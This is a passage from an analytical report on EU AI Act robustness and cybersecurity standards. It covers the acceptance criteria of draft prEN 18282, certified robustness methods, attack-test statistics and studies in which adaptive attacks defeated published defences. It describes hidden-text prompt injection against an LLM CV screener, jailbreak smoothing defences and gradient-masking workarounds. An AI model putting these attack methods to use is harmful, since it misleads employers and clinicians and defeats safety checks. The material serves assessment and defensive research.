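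The acceptance criteria are in clause 11.9. In the CEN edition, clauses 11.9 and 12 both begin on page 39. In the German edition, according to DIN's contents list, clause 11.9 and the first three parts of clause 12 all begin on page 40. The criteria therefore occupy less than a page, although they have to cover every type of test and every kind of high-risk system, from exam grading to tumour detection. That is too little space for separate numerical limits, so the clause more likely requires the provider to set its own criteria in proportion to the risk and compare the results with them. It could still contain one strict rule, such as a ban on changing the criteria after the test.

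### What an assessor could fail

The committee undertakes in the scope to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Such criteria need not be numerical. For instance, two assessors will agree on whether a report states how many attempts the testers made, but this doesn't show whether the system is hard to attack. The criteria also apply to only one solution and one goal at a time. A filter might achieve its goal of removing all invisible text from CVs, but an applicant could still list false skills in tiny, visible type.

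The third and fourth principles in the introduction qualify the undertaking further. The third allows a provider that finds a specific technique "not reasonably attainable" to use alternative measures, as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation. Under the fourth, the standard aims at proportionate mitigation in line with the state of the art and does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, so a successful attack after release will not by itself prove that the provider broke the standard. The third gives the provider more room, because the provider decides what is attainable and then writes the justification.

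Suppose two companies sell CV-screening tools and run the same test, in which hidden text tries to change the shortlist. The first company sets its limit at changes in 20% of cases and measures 15%, while the second sets its limit at 5% and measures 8%. If clause 11.9 leaves the limit to the provider, the first tool passes and the second fails, even though hidden text changes the second tool's shortlist less often. Both decisions are objective in the sense that any assessor would reach them.

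Under such a standard, an assessor could reject a file that:

- contains no adversarial tests for a system that reads strangers' documents
- lists a threat but no measure against it
- replaces a standard technique without a justification
- reports results that miss the provider's own limit

It would be much harder for an assessor to reject a file on the grounds that the limit is generous or the testers gave up early. The assessor could still argue that a 15% success rate is not "appropriate" under Article 15 itself. But once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the provider benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. To act against the first company, an authority would have to show that 15% is too high, and the standard gives no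 figure to support that.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements listed in Annex ZA, which the Commission requires in a harmonised standard to map its clauses to the law. The draft's introduction mentions only Article 15(5), and the committee leaves conventional IT security to other standards. The CV tool's weakness could therefore go untested, because it starts in ordinary text-extraction software. The provider might treat that software as conventional IT, while the supplier has no reason to check for text that misleads a language model in its IT security tests.

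Providers of biometric systems do not need a notified body if they apply the standards in full. It is unclear whether the company behind the distress score would still meet that condition if it replaced a defence listed in prEN 18282 with an alternative that it justifies itself. The company will answer that the standard allows the swap. A notified body might reply that the permission appears only in the introduction, and that the drafting rules for European standards keep requirements out of introductions. The final text should settle this, because otherwise a provider could use its own justification to avoid the only outside review of that justification.

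### Other standards and certificates

None of the other documents that a provider might present for Article 15 is known to contain a pass mark for adversarial input.

| Document | Position in late 2026 | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft, after public enquiry | Process and tests; any pass mark probably left to the provider |
| Accuracy and robustness standard | In preparation, numbering changed | Not yet known |
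| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, neural networks | Adopted in Europe as a technical report | Overview of methods |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International standard | Method, based on mathematical proof |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Planned | Method expected |
| ETSI EN 304 223, AI security | European standard, no presumption under the AI Act | Process |
| Certificate under Article 42(2) | Available in law | Whatever the certification scheme sets |

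The companion standard on accuracy and robustness is hard to trace. It used to be part 2 of prEN 18229, JTC 21's framework for trustworthy AI, but a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now gives logging as part 1, transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3. The same list includes prEN 18281, which, judging by its title, sets a method for evaluating accurate computer vision systems. The Commission asked for robustness and cybersecurity specifications as separate items. If the drafters follow the Act's division, the robustness standard will deal with accidents and leave deliberate attacks to prEN 18282. In that case, conformity with the robustness standard would not show a hospital that anyone had tested its scan software against an attacker.

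The ISO/IEC 24029 series concerns neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) summarise its three parts in *Lost in Vagueness*. Part 1 sorts methods of assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops against a reference set, formal methods give mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiment and expert judgement. Part 2 describes formal methods and had not become a European standard when they wrote the paper. Part 3, the most relevant to attacks, should cover adversarial robustness and changes in the data.

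Tamponi and colleagues mistakenly call Part 1 a harmonised standard. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, and the Commission had cited no standard under the AI Act at the time. Part 1 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system could meet that description if an assessor applied it literally to attacks, and prEN 18282 expressly states that this is not its aim.

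ETSI's standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, organised as principles for each stage from design to retirement. An assessor could use it to check that a developer ran security tests before release, but it does not set the results the model must achieve. ETSI is the third recognised European standards body, but the Commission asked the other two, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI Act standards. Following the ETSI standard gives a provider no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it.

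The Act's other route to a presumption of conformity is Article 42(2), which accepts a certificate or statement of conformity issued under a cybersecurity scheme, but only if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The Cybersecurity Act lets a scheme allow manufacturers of low-risk products to issue such statements themselves, so in principle the presumption could rest on a provider's own declaration.

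The main task is to check what the certificate covers. Suppose the maker of the scan software presents a certificate for the server that stores the images, based on tests of its encryption and access controls. The certificate is relevant to Article 15, because an attacker needs access to the files before changing any pixels. But it does not cover how the software handles an image that someone has already changed, so the presumption of conformity does not cover this either. Article 42(2) contains no test method, so any attack test has to come from the certification scheme.

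### Whether one standard can set the threshold

Tamponi and colleagues argue that judging a system's robustness requires specifying both the "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and the "robustness to what", meaning the changes the system must withstand. A robustness claim that leaves out either has no definite meaning.

For the first question, they use the example of a filter that selects safe videos for children. Such a filter should have high precision, meaning few of the videos it lets through are harmful, even if it blocks some good ones. A shop trying to detect thieves may prefer high recall, meaning it misses few of them, even if it gets more false alarms. An attack might leave one measure intact while greatly reducing the other, so reporting only overall accuracy could hide the damage. The provider first measures performance under normal conditions,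 then decides how large a drop to tolerate, allowing less where errors are more dangerous.

For the second question, the relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of AI that reads medical images. The first, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, used six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths, and reported attack success rates. The second, on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained a model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, without any attacks. Both studies used the same kind of neural network and the same main measure, how well the model separates ill patients from healthy ones before and after the change. Yet a score from the second study would be no evidence that the scan software resists someone who alters pixels. With only two studies, the comparison illustrates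 the argument rather than testing it, though the argument doesn't need many cases.

For the CV tool, the "of what" might be the composition of the shortlist, and the "to what" might be hidden instructions, hidden skills and tiny visible text. A security threat model covers the second question more fully because it also includes the attacker's knowledge and budget.

Tamponi and colleagues therefore conclude that horizontal standards, which apply to all sectors, are not enough on their own. They worry that requirements general enough for every system leave so much to interpretation that providers will comply only superficially. They point to the Commission's own standardisation request, M/593, which asks for verifiable technical specifications and at least a range of options for providers to choose from according to the system's purpose. Their proposal would keep a horizontal core and add standards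 for each domain that list the changes systems in that domain must withstand. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of methods and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute between official updates.

In a 2024 brief, the Commission's Joint Research Centre instead favours a small number of common requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary, and expects the common requirements to be precise enough to apply. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the brief and doubt that a standard can be both common to all sectors and precise enough to apply. The short acceptance clause in prEN 18282 gives their doubt some support.

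There is still a good case for horizontal standards that leave the threshold to the provider. A single limit for all high-risk systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others. An attack success rate of 5% might be tolerable for a tool that sorts complaints and dangerous for one that looks for tumours. A fixed limit would also go out of date quickly, since a model that withstands 95% of today's attacks may withstand far fewer next year, and revising a standard takes much longer than a year. Separate standards for each sector would need more experts and more time, and even the common standards are late. Tamponi and colleagues themselves accept that horizontal standards are more efficient to develop and maintain.

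The proposed list of changes for each domain works well for accidents, because experts can catalogue how scanners and accents vary. It is weaker against attackers, who can read the list and choose a change that is not on it. The list could also lower the standard of testing if providers treated it as complete.

A standard can let providers choose their own limit on the failure rate and still set rules for the test, because the tolerable failure rate varies by sector much more than the conditions for a credible attack test do. A horizontal standard could require every provider to state its threat model, allow testers at least a set amount of effort against the finished system, and fix the limit before testing starts. The first company in the example above could still choose 20%, but an assessor could see how hard the testers had tried and ask why the limit was so high. Rules like these would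 fit under the headings of clause 11, and whether the committee has written them matters more than whether it has chosen a number.

### After the public enquiry

The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft, opened on 7 May 2026. The Serbian standards body's notice, *Artificial intelligence* (ISS, 2026), dates the next stage to 6 July, and DIN accepted comments until 15 July. There seems to be no public report of how the national bodies voted. The Luxembourg list still showed prEN 18282 as under development after the first AI Act standard was published in July. A June catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft forecast publication on 12 January 2027.

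prEN 18282 may be published without the usual formal vote. In October 2025, to speed up work on the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC's technical board allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard directly after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. So if a national body asked in July for a minimum attack effort in clause 11.5, the first version could appear without it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the board also asked for small drafting groups of already active experts to finish the texts. That makes it harder for newcomers, including security researchers, to influence them. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and it isn't publicly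 known whether they will apply it to prEN 18282.

The first AI Act standard to complete the process, EN 18286, covers quality management. It came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one of a wider set. The Commission cited it through an implementing decision that took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's update of 2 December, describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act and notes that the presumption of conformity it gives concerns Article 17. As of early December 2026, no standard covering Article 15 had followed. The CV tool's provider can thus gain a presumption that its test procedures are in order, but no presumption about how the tool responds to a manipulated CV.

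The Commission took less than three months to cite EN 18286 after publication. At that pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January could be cited by spring 2027, well before the duties for listed uses begin in December. The review may be harder this time. The Commission assesses AI Act standards itself instead of hiring consultants, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the checklist for such reviews requires the mandatory parts of a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A clause that lets each provider choose its own limit, or replace a technique with one it prefers, could fail that check. The Commission could then refuse to cite the standard or cite it with a restriction.

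Outsiders can do little to influence the review because they cannot freely read the text. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations work. Her request is reasonable because citing a standard has legal effect. In a reply the Ombudsman published, the Commission describes manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant", which is stronger than a presumption that an authority can rebut.

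Providers cannot wait for the outcome. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of linking them to the publication of standards. If the Commission has cited no cybersecurity standard by 2 December 2027, the CV tool's provider will have to show directly that it meets Article 15, and the company behind the distress score will need a notified body.

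## What mathematical proof and test statistics can guarantee

A provider that must show resistance to attack without a harmonised standard can offer two kinds of numerical evidence. The first is a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a stated size alters the system's output. The second is a record of failed attacks, from which testers can calculate an upper limit on how often such attacks succeed. The proof holds against every attacker who stays below the stated size, but researchers can prove this only for very small changes, mostly to images. The statistical limit can cover any attack that testers know how to try, but it holds only for attackers who choose inputs the way the testers did.

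### Certified robustness

An image classifier takes an input x, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "tumour" or "no tumour". It has certified robustness at x with radius r if someone has proved that every input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

receives the same label as x. The double bars stand for a measure of distance, and there are several. Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can spend the radius on one large change or on many small ones. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may alter every value a little. The ℓ0 distance counts how many values changed, regardless of how much.

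The measure and the radius define what the attacker may change, which is part of a threat model. The attacker's knowledge does not matter, because the proof covers every input in the region, including those that only someone with the model's parameters could find. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts such proofs with ordinary testing, which checks one input at a time.

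A certificate of this kind covers a single input and shows only that the label is stable, so the label may still be wrong. To describe a whole model, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a proven radius of at least r.

### Verifying a trained network

One way to get a certificate is to analyse the network itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, divide the methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether any input within the radius gets a different label. A conservative method calculates, layer by layer, outer limits on the values that a changed input could produce. If the label stays the same for all values within those limits, the method issues a certificate. Otherwise it issues none, even though there may be no input within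 the radius that changes the label. The leading tools combine the two by calculating limits, splitting unresolved problems into smaller ones and repeating until they have an answer or run out of time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual competition for these tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The 18 problems for this network range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, so its size alone is a poor guide to how much of an attack the tools can rule out.

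Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They were kept this small because larger ones are so difficult to verify, and they label only about 60% of the images correctly even without an attack.

Time limits also affect the results. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. Two were trained to withstand changes of up to two brightness steps in every value of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. The standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the tool ran out of time on 6.6% of images. A wider version had 60.3%, with 14.3% unresolved. The wider network's true figure could be as high as 74.6%, so either network might be the more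 robust. An assessor who compared only the certified accuracies would prefer the standard network, although the difference may be due to the limit on computing time.

The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking the required counterexample. The number of such answers ranged from one for the winner to 955 for an early prototype, whose developer partly blames a late bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce the input that causes it, so a false proof may go unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample. An assessor who receives a proof should at least ask whether a second, independent tool confirms it. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that others can check.

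Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. For inputs very close to the boundary between two labels, the result can depend on the software version and the hardware. A certificate calculated in a laboratory may therefore fail for a few borderline scans on the hospital's computers.

A developer can also design the network so that the limits are easy to calculate. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. If a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score f(x), no change to the input smaller than |f(x)|/K can flip the label. With K = 1 and a score of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.3. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually far too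 loose to be useful. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, which keeps the constant at 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network gives a certificate in the same pass that produces the label.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works without analysing the network. Two papers proved weaker guarantees for it before Cohen and colleagues proved the tight one that later work builds on. The method takes any classifier f and makes many copies of the input, adding random noise to every value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It runs f on each copy and returns the label that f gives most often. This majority vote is a new, "smoothed" classifier.

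Suppose there are only two labels and f returns "tumour" for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then keeps that label for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof looks for the worst case. An attacker's change δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that return "tumour" for a share p of the original cloud, the one that suffers most from the move separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to it. After the move, the share of "tumour" votes is still

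Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the worst case, the original label's vote share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖, the size of the change to the input, is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and p is the label's vote share on the unchanged input. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee applies to a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this information alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same vote shares would switch its label.

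If σ = 0.25, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 0.32/√150,528, or about 0.0008, about a fifth of one of the 255 brightness steps. Within the same radius, the attacker could instead change about 6,700 values by one full step, or a single value by about 82 steps.

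Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious lower limit for p, which left at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius for any one image. This took 110 seconds per image for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the tester can conclude only that p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. With 100,000 copies, a 0.1% risk and σ = 0.25, the radius cannot exceed about 0.95, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify.

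The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a hospital using the scan software would have to run the voting version. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds and declined to answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can also deliberately provoke refusals, even within the certified radius. For a tumour detector, this would be tolerable if a radiologist looked at every refused scan, since a delay does less harm than a missed tumour.

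### Certified results so far

The results below come from research data sets. A tumour detector with two labels might do better or worse.

| Source and method | Data | Attacker's limit | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
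| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | Euclidean distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Ladner and colleagues, verified standard network | CIFAR-10 | 2 brightness steps per value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Ladner and colleagues, verified standard network | CIFAR-10 | 8 brightness steps per value | 57.2% | 35.5% |

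*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters, making them the largest certified models. Earlier networks of this type mostly had no more than a few hundred million parameters and gained little from further growth. On ImageNet, the new model raised certified accuracy at distance 1 by about eight percentage points over the best earlier Lipschitz result, but more than three quarters of the images still have no certificate at that distance. The model does better at the smaller distance of 0.14, but a change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, alters each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

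At distance 1, the smoothed classifier from 2019 still has the higher certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because it can wrongly certify an image, even if this happens less than 0.1% of the time. This objection seems overstated, because so few errors matter little next to the share of images for which their own model gives no certificate. Their objection that smoothing takes too much computation is stronger. It needs thousands of passes through the model per image, so most studies certify no more than 1,000 test images.

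More recent smoothing methods first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of AI that generates images by removing noise step by step. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the best results to date for Euclidean distance on three standard data sets, including ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified 250 ImageNet images. With so few images, chance can shift a certified accuracy near 50% by about six percentage points in either direction, so small differences between such studies are weak evidence that one method is better.

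### Changes outside the certified region

The proof does not show whether a change larger than the radius will fool the classifier. Many realistic changes are far larger than the radius of 0.32 in the worked example. Brightening the whole 224 by 224 image by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of about 1.5, almost five times the radius. An attacker who covers a ten by ten pixel square with a patch, moving each value by half its range, makes a change of about 8.7, or 27 times the radius.

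Researchers can write proofs for other kinds of change, but each kind needs its own mathematical description. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers small movements of a camera in a room. Its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, much less than a camera on a real robot would move.

The proof also covers only the network. In the hospital, someone with access to the files could replace a patient's scan with a healthy person's, and the software would correctly find no tumour. Likewise, a proof about the CV tool's ranking model would not cover the text-extraction software.

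Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it gives no certificate for the next patient's scan. A Lipschitz network can provide one, because it calculates a certified radius for every new input with almost no extra computation. If a scan arrives with a certified radius of 0.14 and someone has altered it by less than that, the unaltered scan would have received the same label. The hospital could send every scan with a small radius to a radiologist. A large radius would not show that a scan is genuine, though, because an attacker who makes a bigger change may produce an image that the network mislabels with a large radius.

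### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify, partly because the distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Removing the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. Another reason is the design of the networks. Hu and colleagues left out attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate parts of an input to one another, because there is no straightforward way to limit its Lipschitz constant.

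The 2026 competition includes a text benchmark with two small networks that classify sentences. One of them recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to a point with 30 coordinates. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the points for a set of generated misspellings, word changes and rewordings. The tools then have to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof covers the whole box, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and the proof leaves out the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

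Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply smoothing directly to a large language model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Their method splits the input into a fixed part, which the attacker cannot change, and a variable part. It repeatedly deletes random pieces of the variable part and combines the results into an answer. They use the probability that a random deletion removes the attacker's words to derive a guarantee in ℓ0 distance, which means it holds only if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of units of text. They also trained the model to handle text with gaps.

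In tests on Llama-3, a publicly available model, the method reduced the success rate of attacks that use the model's internal gradients from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter single characters. The 1.2% was measured against one family of attacks, and only the ℓ0 limit is guaranteed. An assessor would need that limit stated in words or characters, because a limit of five words would not cover an attacker who writes fifty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) is an attempt to provide similar guarantees for conversations with several turns.

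Neither approach fits the CV tool well, so the practical evidence for it is testing. A limit on changed words is meant for attackers who slightly alter an existing text, but an applicant writes the entire CV and can make a hidden list of skills as long as they like.

### What a series of failed attacks shows

Suppose the CV tool's provider makes 300 independent attempts to get a manipulated CV onto the shortlist, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability q of success, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − q)^300, which equals 5% when q ≈ 1%. The provider can therefore state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n attempts that all fail is about 3/n. The same calculation limits the radius in randomised smoothing, with 100,000 noisy copies in place of the 300 attempts.

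A rate below 1% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%. A test of 300 attempts would miss the weakness entirely about 22% of the time, since 0.995^300 ≈ 0.22. The probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success at a rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 300 | 78% |
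| 1,000 | 99% |

An applicant who can test fifty versions of a CV on a copy of the tool would have about a 20% chance of finding one that works. If about 1% of CVs contain hidden text, as the hireEZ data suggest, a tool that reads 100,000 CVs faces about a thousand attempts even if each person applies only once.

The provider can reverse the calculation to find how many test attempts a stronger claim needs. To keep the probability of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 attempts with no successes. This is feasible for an automated test on a language model but not for specialists who build each attack by hand.

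All of these figures assume independent attempts. If a provider takes ten manipulated CVs and submits each one thirty times, the 300 results may provide little more information than ten would. An assessor who sees "0 of 300" should ask how many different attacks were tested.

A larger problem is that the 1% limit applies only to the average success rate over inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. It does not limit the worst case among other inputs, which an attacker is free to choose. Suppose that every test CV contains a hidden instruction in English, and the tool resists them all but fails whenever the instruction is in Hungarian. The success rate in the test would be zero after 300 attempts or 300,000, but every applicant who hid an instruction in Hungarian would succeed.

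Attackers also learn from each attempt. An applicant who sees that one version of a CV ranked two places higher can build the next version from it, so the probability of success grows with every try and the formula no longer holds. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had seemed to work in tests.

Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but its guarantee holds even when an attacker chooses the input, because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen. The attacker can shift the centre of the noise distribution, and the formula accounts for every shift up to the certified radius. An ordinary attack test has no comparable formula connecting the tested inputs to the ones an attacker will choose.

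### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even when testers and users draw their inputs in the same way, a test of a few hundred inputs can miss failures that appear after a hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating these failures in advance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce acceptable answers 99 times and the unwanted behaviour on the hundredth. The method measures the probability that each test input produces the unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability, and can do so even when no single answer shows that behaviour.

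This probability gives information that a count of successes does not. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every manipulated CV has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, or that one in 200 works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an applicant who finds the working version can reuse and share it.

The method converts each probability p in the test into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, from 1,000 test inputs, how dangerous the worst of 100,000 inputs would be.

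The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on two of its Claude models and the corresponding base models. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of the scores.

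The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If most forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been off by a factor of a thousand or more. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to only ten points depends heavily on which inputs were in the test. An assessor could use such a forecast to decide whether a larger test is needed, but it would be too uncertain to decide whether the system passes.

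The forecasts also assume that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments assume that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release can bring the two distributions closer, though it can't show how users will change over time. With the CV tool, applicants could change their behaviour quickly. Once one applicant publishes a hidden sentence that works, others will copy it, and the provider's forecast will no longer apply to the CVs the tool receives.

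## Experiments comparing fixed attack tests with attackers who adapt

The CV tool's provider could run a published collection of attacks against its tool and report how many worked. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly taken defences that did well in tests like this and tried adaptive attacks on them. The defences usually did much worse, and some added no protection at all. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how well passing a fixed set of attacks predicts resistance to a real attacker.

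### Defences for image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, most attempts to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several teams built detectors to reject such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with different levels of knowledge, from those unaware that a detector existed to those who knew its design and parameters.

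One of the defences retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an additional label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly against the retrained classifier, and the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before. Against fully informed attackers, five of the ten detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

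Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which is calculated from the model's parameters and shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel pushes the model towards a wrong label. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction, recalculates and repeats. A defence can spoil this calculation without making the model harder to fool. Suppose the software rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and no longer shows the attacker which way to change the pixel. A slightly larger change still moves the pixel to the next level and can fool the model.

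Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this effect in seven of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Some defences used steps similar to rounding. Others added randomness, so that each calculation gave a different answer, or processed the image in so many stages that the gradient vanished or became extremely large. Athalye and colleagues overcame these obstacles with fairly simple changes to the attack. Depending on the defence, they replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation in the gradient calculation, averaged over many random draws, or reformulated the problem to avoid the long chain of stages. They had full access to each model and changed the input no more than its designers had allowed. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partly.

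One defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but when Athalye and colleagues carried it out, the model's accuracy fell to zero. The table gives this result and four others, all from attacks with full access to the model that could change every value in the image by up to about eight of 255 brightness steps.

| Defence | Measure | Designers' own test | Adaptive attack |
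|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (similar to rounding), with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first | Robust accuracy | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Robust accuracy | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd, a detector | Share of attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |

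Adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model the correct labels for them, did better on its own. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for one such model, which kept about 47% accuracy under the same limit. Adding thermometer encoding lowered accuracy, because the model then trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

An assessor can look for signs of a hidden gradient in a provider's report without running any attack. Something is wrong if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with access, if a single large step works better than many small ones, or if the model keeps some accuracy even when the attacker can change the image without limit. The thermometer encoding paper reported the first of these signs. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut the classifier's accuracy to 67%, while the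 paper's own attack with full access left it at 80%.

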